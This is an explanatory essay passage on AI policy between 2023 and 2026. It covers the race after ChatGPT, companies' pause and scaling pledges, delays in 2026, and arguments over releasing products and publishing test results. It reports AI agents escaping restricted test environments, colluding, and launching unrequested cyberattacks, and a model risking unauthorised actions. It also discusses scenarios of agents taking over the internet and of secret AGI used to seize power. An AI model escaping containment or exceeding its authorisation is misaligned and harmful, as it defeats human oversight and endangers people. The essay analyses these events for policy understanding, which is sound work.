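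Worry about children grew after several families blamed chatbots for their teenagers' suicides. A Florida mother sued Character.AI in October 2024, and a Californian couple sued OpenAI in August 2025. The next month parents testified before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley. He and Richard Blumenthal, who had led the Senate hearing of May 2023, then introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. In 2023 the two senators had wanted to require licenses for models like GPT-4. California enacted safeguards for companion chatbots in October 2025.

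Some of the pressure of 2023 continued. The level of concern barely changed, the same institute organised the main petitions, the same senators wrote bills, and SB 53 kept the computing threshold from Biden's order. But the pressure that politicians had most reason to heed in 2026 was largely new, and came from parents, workers afraid for their jobs, and residents objecting to particular data centres. Many of these residents would probably have objected to any warehouse of the same size that used as much electricity.

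ChatGPT still contributed indirectly to the new pressure. It helped set off the investment boom that paid for the data centres, and the data centres angered people who lived near them. On this account, the acceleration came first and caused the opposition. People who voted to ban a data centre in 2026 may never have used a chatbot or heard of the extinction statement.

### Whether the early alarm backfired

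Some people who took the risk of extinction seriously worried in 2023 that the publicity had come too soon. If dangerous AI was more than ten years away, they feared, then by about 2028 the public would have seen useful AI, job losses and misinformation, but no catastrophe. That would make the politicians and scientists who had spoken of extinction look foolish and the researchers who had concentrated on everyday harms look right. Campaigners would then struggle to get people to listen just as the real danger arrived. Others replied that AI would keep improving so visibly that nobody would call the warnings a false alarm.

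So far, the replies seem more accurate than the warning. Public concern has not fallen since 2023, and large majorities want AI kept under human control. In the October 2026 report carried by Fortune, the Associated Press described the risk of AI escaping human control as a growing concern that had once been "the stuff of science fiction", and noted that company leaders were themselves calling for a slowdown. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told its reporters that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also mentioned *The Terminator* and said people could relate to it.

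David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, also ridiculed the warnings, declaring in August 2025 that the "Doomer narratives" had been wrong. But the Republicans had promised a year earlier to scrap Biden's order, mainly because they thought regulation held back innovation. The later summits dropped catastrophic risk after changes of host and government, without anyone first having to show that the warnings were mistaken.

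The prediction has not had a proper test, because it depended on slow progress and progress was fast. It also concerned 2028, which is still more than a year away. The part about everyday harms has held up fairly well. Those harms became the basis of most political action on AI, and campaigners who want limits on frontier models now depend on allies who got involved because of their electricity bills.

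## Whether AI developers slowed down

No AI company paused after the letter of March 2023, and the largest ones had already begun to speed up. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed training frontier models, citing safety. But few people outside the two companies had used the models that prompted these delays, so the delays are weak evidence that developers become more careful when the public sees what AI can do.

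### ChatGPT ended Google's restraint

Google had a fluent chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021. It kept LaMDA from the public, partly because a program that made things up could embarrass a company people relied on for facts. This meant giving up a product, and Geoffrey Hinton later praised Google for the decision. ChatGPT's release led Google to change course within weeks. Managers declared a "code red" in December 2022, according to the *New York Times*. In a presentation that the newspaper saw in January 2023, they planned more than 20 new products for the year and said Google would "recalibrate" the level of risk it accepted when releasing AI.

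Google had held its chatbots back for about two years, then released one, Bard, less than four months after ChatGPT came out. It announced Bard on 6 February 2023 and opened it to people in the United States and Britain on 21 March, the day before the date on the pause letter. Bloomberg reported in April that some of the staff who assessed Bard's risks had thought it was not ready, and that their manager had overruled them. The manager replied that a group of senior leaders had approved a limited, experimental launch.

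Microsoft was just as eager. It announced its new Bing the day after Google announced Bard, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told *The Verge* that he wanted people to know "we made [Google] dance". The *New York Times* later quoted an email in which a Microsoft executive told colleagues it would be a fatal error to worry then about things the company could fix later.

Investors also put more money into generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. Private investment in it reached $25.2 billion in 2023, about eight times the 2022 figure, according to Stanford HAI's 2024 AI Index, while private investment in AI as a whole fell slightly. General enthusiasm for technology would have raised both figures, so the new money probably had a lot to do with ChatGPT and the image generators that came out a few months before it.

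The six-month pause proposed in the letter would have run from late March to late September 2023. In April, TechCrunch reported that Anthropic was asking investors for money to build a model ten times as capable as the strongest then available. On 10 May, Google announced that it was training its next model, Gemini. In December, it reported that the largest version of Gemini beat GPT-4 on most standard tests.

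OpenAI came closest to doing what the letter asked. It was not training GPT-5 in May 2023, but Sam Altman did not tell the Senate that this was a change of plan. The company had finished training GPT-4 only the previous August, and a successor would need more chips and data than it had. No rival announced a model as strong as GPT-4 until December 2023, but that gap mostly reflects how long such models take to build rather than a pause.

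The race also affected testing. After the Bletchley summit, Matt Clifford warned MPs that competition would leave less time for it. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that some testers were getting only days to examine OpenAI's latest models. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, so some of the reduction may be harmless. Still, testing time did fall, as Clifford had predicted.

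### What Anthropic gave up by holding Claude back

Anthropic had shown more patience. It trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research before offering it to customers. It released Claude in March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT came out.

*Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compared this with OpenAI's conduct. The paper is about costly signals, which it defines as statements or actions for which the sender "will pay a price", whether political, reputational or financial, if it backs down. The idea comes from the study of international relations, where a government that wants others to believe its promise has to ensure that it would suffer for breaking it. A company that merely says it cares about safety has not sent a costly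 signal, because a reckless company could say the same.

OpenAI tried to signal caution by publishing a long account of GPT-4's dangers and its work to reduce them. CSET judged that ChatGPT's earlier launch had overshadowed this effort by setting off a rush in which other companies cut corners. Anthropic waited to release its own product until another company had released a comparable one, which showed that it was willing to avoid feeding such a rush. CSET classed Anthropic's sacrifice as an instalment cost, meaning a loss that continues over time and can't be recovered. Anthropic lost users, publicity and probably investment for each month it waited.

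Helen Toner, who co-wrote the report criticising OpenAI, was on the company's board at the time. The *New York Times* later reported that Altman had complained to her about the report. The board dismissed him that November, and she left the board when he returned five days later.

It is harder to show that Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude slowed other developers. Few outsiders knew about Claude in 2022, so few could have taken the delay as a signal. *The Atlantic* reported in November 2023 that OpenAI had rushed to release ChatGPT partly because it had heard that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. If so, Claude sped up the race even while Anthropic kept it private. The restraint was also temporary. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it said outperformed GPT-4.

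Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's six months of work on GPT-4 both began before the public had seen ChatGPT. The two companies were being careful while the public knew little about what they had built, and they had less time to be careful after ChatGPT's release.

### Promises to stop under certain conditions

The companies refused a fixed-length pause, but several later promised to stop under conditions they would judge themselves. Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. The policy sorted models into safety levels, much as laboratories sort dangerous viruses, and attached precautions to each level. If its models became more dangerous than its precautions could handle, Anthropic would stop training stronger ones until the precautions were adequate.

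OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI would test each model for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and rate the danger from low to critical. It would not release a model still rated high after it had added safeguards, or continue developing one still rated critical. Google DeepMind published a similar framework in May 2024, days before sixteen companies made their promises at the Seoul summit.

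Political pressure had some influence on developers. The British government had asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies in time for the Bletchley summit, and several did. But these policies require little of a company until one of its models reaches a threshold set in the policy. By then, the company has already paid to train the model, and its competitors may be weeks behind.

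OpenAI and Anthropic loosened their promises as their models approached those thresholds. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it would announce any such change publicly. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its original pledge to stop. According to TIME, the company would now consider a delay if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Its leaders argued that stopping would help nobody while others carried on, the same objection Google's Sundar Pichai had made to the pause letter.

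The frameworks still had some effect. OpenAI delayed training that August partly because of its category of critical danger. Anthropic's new policy committed it to publishing regular risk reports, and METR, an outside non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed part of one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but called it "plausible" that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

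### Restricted releases in the first half of 2026

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a 38-page essay on the dangers of powerful AI. He said that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023", even though talk of AI had moved from danger to opportunity (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He thought the gloomiest warnings had peaked in 2023 and 2024 and had often sounded like religion or science fiction.

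On 7 April Anthropic published a 244-page description of Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model, and said it would not release the model generally. This meant giving up a large amount of potential revenue. According to *The Deferral Trap*, Mythos was so good at cyberattacks that Anthropic thought a broad release would be irresponsible. Anthropic instead gave selected technology companies access so that they could strengthen their defences before other developers had similar models.

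The American government then began to interfere with releases. *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, describes officials changing their minds about who should have access to Mythos and pressuring OpenAI over security concerns about its GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI released those models first to "a small group of trusted partners". Chatham House pointed out that the administration was regulating powerful AI in a way it had previously indicated it would not, and was worried by its changes of approach. The officials were acting on national security concerns rather than opinion polls, and most voters had no access to the models involved.

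### OpenAI delays training

That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their restricted environment and carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August, gave this incident as one of two reasons for a slower approach. The other was preliminary evidence that Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released, might reach the critical level for cyberattacks under the company's framework. OpenAI said it would secure its research systems better, do more research on making models behave as intended, and expand its monitoring of the reasoning that models write out before they answer. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported the same day that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety.

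By 11 September OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra. Whatever the pause in training delayed, it did not keep Astra off the market for long.

At a staff meeting, Altman raised the possibility of a voluntary pause that OpenAI would coordinate with its rivals, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). The discussion followed widely shared online warnings from former AI researchers, employee resignations, and disclosures about AI agents working together to escape their test environments. People who had worked on the models were now telling the public about dangers they could not check by using a product.

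Siddiqui also noticed a commercial reason to slow down. Astra was so popular that OpenAI lacked the computing power to serve everyone, and it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company short of computing power loses less by postponing a large training run, because it can use the same chips to serve customers. The shortage probably made the safety reasons easier to act on, but it doesn't show that they were false.

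### Amodei's case for pacing

The next day, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also thought that a more capable group of agents, behaving as badly as OpenAI's had, could do catastrophic damage. Such a group might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

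He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier company would let outside evaluators work inside it, with access like an employee's, to check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, despite the difficulty of checking whether they complied.

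Anthropic committed only to the first step, which did not require it to slow its training. The second step would need government help, partly because some agreements between competitors are legally difficult. Amodei added that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

He also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023. He argued that its advocates could not say what they would do with the extra time, because the models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. Studying them to learn how to control advanced AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, in his view, researchers could learn a great deal from the models they had, so another year or two would be much more useful.

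This argument has some merit, but it is stronger against the pause letter's research purpose than against its other aims. The Future of Life Institute also wanted time for companies to agree on safety rules and for governments to set up regulators. Companies and governments could have done these things in 2023 without better models to study, and Amodei was asking for much the same things three years later.

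Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk responded favourably. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives could push companies into a race to the bottom, but did not want AI companies to police themselves. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. It had made a profit for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

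### The White House preferred speed

On 28 September OpenAI held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk that it would take unauthorised actions. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, who led OpenAI's work on safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The delay was a real sacrifice but a short one, because OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

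The heads of the leading companies met President Trump the following day. Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). Six companies signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

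Trump rejected the slower pace but kept some of the checks. The agreement included both internal and outside audits, and the White House was considering making it legally binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Amodei later said its signatories had endorsed steps similar to his embedded evaluators. But a joint limit on the rate of progress would have needed the government's support, and without it each company had to decide for itself how much delay to accept.

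### Anthropic speeds up, then waits

Five weeks after that meeting, the outside group METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as quickly as a year earlier, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, examining internal data and interviewing roughly 15 employees. Amodei published his call for a slower pace midway through the assessment.

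The estimate is rough. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the researchers analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 times when they included models from other companies. METR was confident that growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI. Most of the tests had clear right answers, so progress may have been slower on work that doesn't.

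Readers also have to take much of this on trust. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it free access to their models. It would have had little to gain from embarrassing Anthropic, which had invited the review.

Other evidence also shows acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found in April that progress had sped up on three of four measures, mainly because of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Google released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. These releases show that Google was not holding back products while its rivals talked about pacing, though frequent releases don't prove that a company is training its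 largest models faster.

On 30 November Anthropic announced its own delay. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". But Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and security before training its next generation of models. It had therefore postponed the next model's pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of data. According to the passage quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, the decision did not follow any incident. Amodei called six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies were rarely more than a few months apart.

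Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that, as a second measure, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. Amodei presented this experiment as a first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Lotz also dated a delay in OpenAI's training to September. This may be a second delay, or a loose date for the one in August.

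Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. They proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people. They also wrote that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

### How much is six weeks?

If Anthropic stopped improving its models for six weeks of a year and worked at twice its earlier pace for the other 46, it would make as much progress as it used to make in 92 weeks. At 1.4 times the earlier pace, it would make about 64 weeks' worth, and at 1.1 times, about 51. So unless METR's lowest estimate is right, Anthropic could stop for six weeks and still make more progress than it used to make in a full year.

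The real loss was probably smaller, because Anthropic postponed only the pretraining of its next model. It could keep improving its existing models, and a company that uses AI to speed up its research would lose some of that help only if the next model arrived late. Six weeks may still matter a great deal relative to rivals, since a three-month lead would shrink by half if nobody else slowed down.

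The two findings are compatible, because METR finished its assessment before Anthropic announced the delay, and a company can speed up for a year and then wait six weeks. Together they show that a company's announcement of caution is a poor guide to its overall speed.

Some readers doubted that the delay was real. In a discussion under StanislavKrym's post, one commenter wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining a group of models and would spend the time on later stages of training, as it would have anyway. Another replied that such a public false claim would probably bring out a whistleblower. Anthropic was also selling itself to investors, who could sue over misleading statements about its next product. Both points make an outright lie unlikely, but they don't rule out a delay that suited the company's schedule.

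Others accepted the delay but thought it far too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argued that making the risk very small would take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wanted to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. If China refused and was determined to race, he wanted development to resume only as fast as needed to avoid losing.

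In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected to the strategy behind the delay. Amodei says that Anthropic makes other companies safer through a "race to the top", in which they copy its good practices to win staff and customers. He admits that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic was pulling its rivals into a race towards superintelligence in order to set standards that he considered woefully inadequate. He credited the company with sometimes doing the right thing against its own interests, but said that at other times it does not.

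### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser who had mocked "Doomer narratives", accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He argued that the company was encouraging state laws that hurt start-ups, which would have more trouble complying than a large company.

Amodei answered that many start-ups were Anthropic's customers, so the company had no reason to harm them. He also pointed to California's SB 53, which Anthropic had supported and which applies its strictest requirements only to large developers. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei listed regulatory capture, hype and "doomerism" as accusations Anthropic had faced for advocating regulation.

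Sacks's theory fits a joint speed limit better than it fits state laws like SB 53. If every company slowed by the same amount, Anthropic, the leader in the autumn of 2026, would stay in front. Amodei himself argued that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A company behind Anthropic would have less reason to agree to such a limit.

But the theory doesn't easily explain why Anthropic would unilaterally delay its next model or withhold Mythos from most customers. It also fits poorly with Anthropic's legislative proposals. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that a federal law should generally leave states free to go further, and that obeying it should not protect AI companies from lawsuits. An industry trying to capture its regulator would more likely want one weak national law and immunity for anyone who followed it. Anthropic may well have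 wanted rules that suited it, but it made some costly decisions before any such rules existed.

### What the developers had seen

In 2023, a product that anyone could try prompted companies to release chatbots sooner and raise more money. The decisions in 2026 to hold something back had different causes.

| Decision in 2026 | What the company gave up | Main trigger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview (April) | General sales of its best model | The model's skill at cyberattacks |
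| OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 at first (mid-2026) | An immediate wide release | Government concerns about security |
| OpenAI paused frontier training (August) | Training time | An internal incident and tests of an unreleased model |
| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | A planned release | Its own safety researchers' findings |
| Anthropic delayed pretraining (November) | At least six weeks | A decision to raise its own safety standards |

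In every case, developers, testers or officials saw the danger first. The public learned about it later from company announcements, journalists and former employees. Most people could not have checked the reports by trying the models.

Companies learn different things from a rival's successful product than from its serious failure. Google learned from ChatGPT that people wanted chatbots and might stop using its search engine. Its managers could see what they would lose by waiting, while the harm from releasing a chatbot too early was uncertain and would fall largely on other people. Amodei learned from OpenAI's incident that a company much like his own had lost control of its agents. He wrote that every frontier company should act as though the incident had been its own, and admitted that Anthropic had experienced similar but less severe ones.

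OpenAI's disclosure therefore influenced a competitor in a way that the pause letter had not. This is one case, and Amodei had worried about AI for years, but it suggests that companies take a documented failure at a rival more seriously than a general warning.

Failures don't always have this effect. After the Bing chatbot had an alarming conversation with a journalist in February 2023, which millions of people could read, Microsoft only limited the length of conversations. The incident was more public than OpenAI's but far less dangerous, which suggests that what a failure reveals about a model matters more than how many people hear about it.

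The difference between 2023 and 2026 also has explanations unrelated to what the public could see. The models of 2026 could do much more damage, so companies might have become more careful even if the public had been able to try all of them. OpenAI and Anthropic also had more to lose in 2026, since both had large revenues and Anthropic was about to sell shares. In early 2023, Google feared for its main business.

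Politics may also have helped. Most Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and Amodei's first essay came out less than two months before the congressional elections. He published the second four weeks after the Democrats won, when, as Lotz noted, calls for new restrictions were growing. Companies that expected legislation had a reason to act first and propose the terms. They also had a reason to present a concession to political pressure as their own foresight, so their stated motives don't show whether that pressure influenced them.

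The timing suggests politics was not the main cause, at least at first. Anthropic withheld Mythos seven months before the election, when few senior congressional staff expected AI to matter much to voters. OpenAI paused training in August for reasons it could trace to particular tests and an incident. The election more plausibly influenced Anthropic's delay in November, which had no comparable trigger.

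## The argument over whether showing capabilities buys caution

Between 2023 and 2025, several people who feared that AI could cause a catastrophe argued that companies should let outsiders see what their models could do. Others with the same fear thought this would mainly attract investors and rivals. The two sides were often arguing about different kinds of openness. A company can release a product, which lets people use a model and shows competitors that customers want one. It can publish test results, which show what a model can do without giving readers access to it. Or it can disclose internal progress by describing models that only its staff are using. ChatGPT was a product release, so its history is much weaker evidence about the other two kinds.

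### OpenAI's case for gradual release

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which the company published between the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4, makes the case for releasing products. The argument has four premises:

1. Planning for advanced AI in the abstract is very difficult, because most expert predictions about new fields have been wrong.
2. People, policymakers and institutions understand AI better once they have experienced its benefits and faults for themselves.
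3. Early models are fairly weak, so society can learn from mistakes while the stakes are low.
4. Society will use the time to adapt its economy and "put regulation in place".

OpenAI concluded that releasing increasingly powerful systems was safer than the sudden arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which might leave people only "one shot to get it right". It added that it would change its plans significantly if releases began to do more harm than good, for instance by "accelerating an unsafe race".

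Scott Alexander (2023), in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, replied that these premises did not justify OpenAI's pace. A company that wanted society to adapt would release one model, wait for people to adjust and for researchers to learn what they could from it, and then release the next. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in November and helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February, and it was already preparing GPT-4.

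Alexander also argued that faster progress increases risk even if each new chatbot is harmless, because it leaves researchers less time to learn how to control more dangerous systems. Forecasters on the website Metaculus had recently moved their estimate for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031, cutting the remaining time from twenty years to eight. He suspected they had overreacted, and their forecast can't show how much of the change OpenAI caused.

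Alexander then guessed at a better argument that OpenAI might have had in mind. An AI may eventually do something, such as killing a few people, that frightens governments and companies into cooperating. Having five years between that scare and a real catastrophe would be far more useful than having five months. Hurrying now might lengthen the interval, because once companies have found the easy improvements, they can progress only by building ever larger computers, which is slow and hard to hide. Alexander was sceptical because the plan works only if companies that hurried early become careful later and governments respond sensibly to the scare.

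The premise about experience has the least support of OpenAI's premises. In March 2023 most Americans who knew of ChatGPT had not used it, and in the British experiment that summer, using it made people calmer. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* later called the gap between how most people used AI and what it could do "immense". Someone who uses a chatbot to tidy up emails learns little about how well it can carry out cyberattacks.

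Legislators made some use of the time. The EU strengthened its rules on general-purpose models after ChatGPT's release, roughly as OpenAI had said governments would, but the US Congress passed no comparable law.

In 2023, OpenAI did not act on its own warning about racing. Google had declared its "code red" before OpenAI published the warning, and OpenAI released GPT-4 soon afterwards. The company could answer that the race was not yet unsafe because that year's models could do only limited damage. But it had not explained how it would recognise an unsafe race. By 2026 it had delayed some training, and OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* supported an organisation for global coordination, "including slowing frontier development when needed". The company also listed an automated AI researcher among its three main goals.

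The theory of gradual release can justify delaying a model as easily as launching it. In 2019 OpenAI at first released only a small version of GPT-2 because it feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports that OpenAI later called this "outsized caution" and blamed it on having expected AGI to arrive as a sudden breakthrough. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disagreed, saying that releasing GPT-2 in stages had already been gradual deployment and that many safety experts had appreciated the care.

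### Critch's defence of a faulty product

In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*, Andrew Critch (2023) credited OpenAI with reducing the risk of human extinction, mainly by releasing products in a "sufficiently helpful-yet-fallible form". He reasoned that people would use a helpful product, notice its faults, and be able to discuss AI in concrete terms. He thought OpenAI's testimony to Congress had also helped.

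Critch, a safety researcher, valued public awareness as a step towards regulation. He put humanity's chance of surviving the next 50 years below 10% without a major international effort to control how people use AI. He had signed the pause letter early and campaigned for it, so he was praising the release of existing models while asking companies to stop training stronger ones.

OpenAI's products and public statements gave critics much more material than more secretive companies did. Critch's second argument was that if critics concentrated on OpenAI for that reason, other companies would learn to say less, and the public would know less about the danger. He compared this to "shooting the messenger".

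Critch did not extend his praise to Microsoft, which he accused of deploying AI recklessly and wanted the government to ban from training large models. Commenters on his post questioned this distinction. One pointed out that Microsoft could act as it did only because OpenAI had chosen it as a partner. Another asked whether Microsoft deserved even more credit by Critch's logic, since its Bing chatbot had misbehaved more obviously than ChatGPT. A third replied that a company trying hard to be safe and failing is more worrying than one that barely tries. This last commenter had not checked the claim with anyone outside the field, and Bing's behaviour did push Gary Marcus into policy work.

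The Senate hearing of May 2023 fits Critch's account of public debate fairly well. Senators had tried ChatGPT and asked about particular failures, such as the invented polling place. But the international regulation he considered necessary had not followed by the end of 2026. His prediction about secrecy is difficult to test because outsiders don't know what companies other than OpenAI chose not to disclose. OpenAI had faced years of criticism and still disclosed the cyberattacks by its own agents in August 2026.

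### If the public would have taken fright anyway

A commenter on Critch's post relayed an objection from a private discussion that the good effects that followed a release might have happened without it. If OpenAI had never released GPT-4, and AI had advanced more slowly because companies felt less pressure to race, the objector argued, some later product would eventually have scared the public. If that scare had come at the same level of capability, people would have had just as much time to respond, and the only effect of releasing GPT-4 would have been more racing between companies.

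Suppose a release brings public alarm forward by *m* months and dangerous AI forward by *n* months. The time society has to prepare between the alarm and the danger then changes by *m* − *n* months. The table illustrates this with invented dates.

| | Public alarm | Dangerous AI | Time to prepare | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No early release | January 2024 | January 2030 | 72 months | |
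| *m* = 12, *n* = 6 | January 2023 | July 2029 | 78 months | +6 |
| *m* = 6, *n* = 12 | July 2023 | January 2029 | 66 months | −6 |
| *m* = *n* = 12 | January 2023 | January 2029 | 72 months | 0 |

The bottom row shows the objection to early release. The public still gets six years of warning, but dangerous AI arrives a year sooner. Safety researchers who were already at work lose that year, because they were worried before they saw a chatbot. They lose *n* months with every early release in the table, whatever the value of *m*.

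Any gain also disappears if the alarm fades or changes nothing. Suppose people stay alarmed for two years, and politicians act only during that time. Society then gets the same two years to act whether the alarm comes early or late, but the release has still brought the danger closer. In the Netherlands, opinion of ChatGPT dipped in the spring of 2023 but recovered by the summer. American concern lasted much longer, but few voters treated AI as a priority.

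Another commenter thought researchers had lost less time than this calculation suggests. Much early work on controlling AI relied on guesses about future systems that language models proved wrong, so those models also let useful research begin sooner. If useful research and dangerous AI both came sooner by the same amount, researchers lost no useful time. This is a better defense of OpenAI's decision to build language models than of its decision to launch ChatGPT, since researchers could already use similar models through the company's API.

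The public did not react to those models in 2022, which counts against a strict version of the objection, that people become alarmed whenever AI reaches a certain level of ability. An easy-to-use product can cause alarm sooner, even if the technology behind it is not new.

But one commenter thought Google and others were only about six months from releasing such a product, which would limit *m* to about six. In that case, ChatGPT's launch gained time only if everything it set off, including Google's hurry and the investment boom, brought dangerous AI forward by less than six months. The same commenter suggested that a slower series of releases might have caused no alarm, because people would have got used to each one. If so, *m* could be much larger.

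Estimates of *n* are even rougher. A different commenter guessed that without OpenAI, the world would have waited another three to seven years for something like ChatGPT, but had little confidence in the figure. The estimate includes the effect of OpenAI's research on GPT-3 and on training with human feedback, so it is a poor measure of the effect of launching a finished chatbot in November 2022.

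### Christiano's case for publishing test results

In July 2023 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, argued that researchers should publish their tests of AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks in many steps. He wanted them to share the test tasks, the results, and descriptions of what the agents did well and badly, even if some of this helped other people build better agents. This was narrower than sharing a product. He was writing at the request of ARC Evals, the testing group that later became METR, which was studying such agents.

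He thought that developers who underestimated their own models would take too few precautions. They might protect a model poorly against theft, for example, or wrongly assume that it couldn't distinguish a test from real use. He also expected officials to respond mainly to evidence of dangerous capabilities, unless an AI caused a serious incident first. Officials would learn more from published results than AI developers would, since developers already knew the models from daily work. The people pushing hardest for progress were therefore the least likely to change their behaviour because of a test report.

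Christiano accepted that the information might speed up AI, but thought this would do less harm than many people feared. He guessed that improving agents enough to speed up progress by one day would slow later progress by half a day, because companies would have fewer easy improvements left to make. He also guessed that a day of preparation once AI was very powerful would be worth at least two days in 2023, since researchers would have more realistic dangers to study. If a later day is worth two days in 2023, the half day gained makes up for the day lost, and if it is worth three, society gains the equivalent of half a day in 2023.

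He was unsure whether accelerating agents was good overall, and he discouraged people from doing it deliberately to improve safety. He was much more confident that sharing information was good. His "wild guess" was that its benefits were five to ten times as large as its downsides, and he thought realistic improvements in understanding could reduce the risk by tens of per cent.

One reader worried that companies would compete for the highest score on tests of dangerous abilities, and suggested publishing only the best result on each task without naming the model. ARC Evals had just done something similar by reporting how many agents completed each task. Governments could use such a report to learn what AI was capable of, while companies would find it harder to use as an advertisement.

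In 2026, test results helped persuade Anthropic to hold back Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI to pause frontier training, which gives Christiano's argument some support. But the companies had those results before the public did. The case for publishing them depends more on how governments and competitors respond, and the evidence on that is weaker.

Christiano's half-day estimate implies that the rush of 2023 slowed later progress. Progress accelerated in 2026 with no sign of such a slowdown, but this does not refute him, because it might have accelerated even more if companies had left the easy improvements until then.

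### Kokotajlo's case against secrecy

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, worried about models that companies had built but not announced. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he guessed that three to nine months usually passed between a frontier capability first existing and the public hearing about it. He expected companies to hide AGI for longer because their leaders would fear a public backlash, a government shutdown, and competitors racing harder to catch up. He also expected them to use the hidden AGI to build still stronger systems.

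Only a few dozen people would then check whether the AI was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo compared this with the Manhattan Project, America's secret atomic bomb programme. Before the first test, some of its physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they did calculations before deciding it was safe. AI developers would face similar arguments, he wrote, with "fewer calculations and more speculation". Even if they got the answer right, the same small group could use its AI to seize power.

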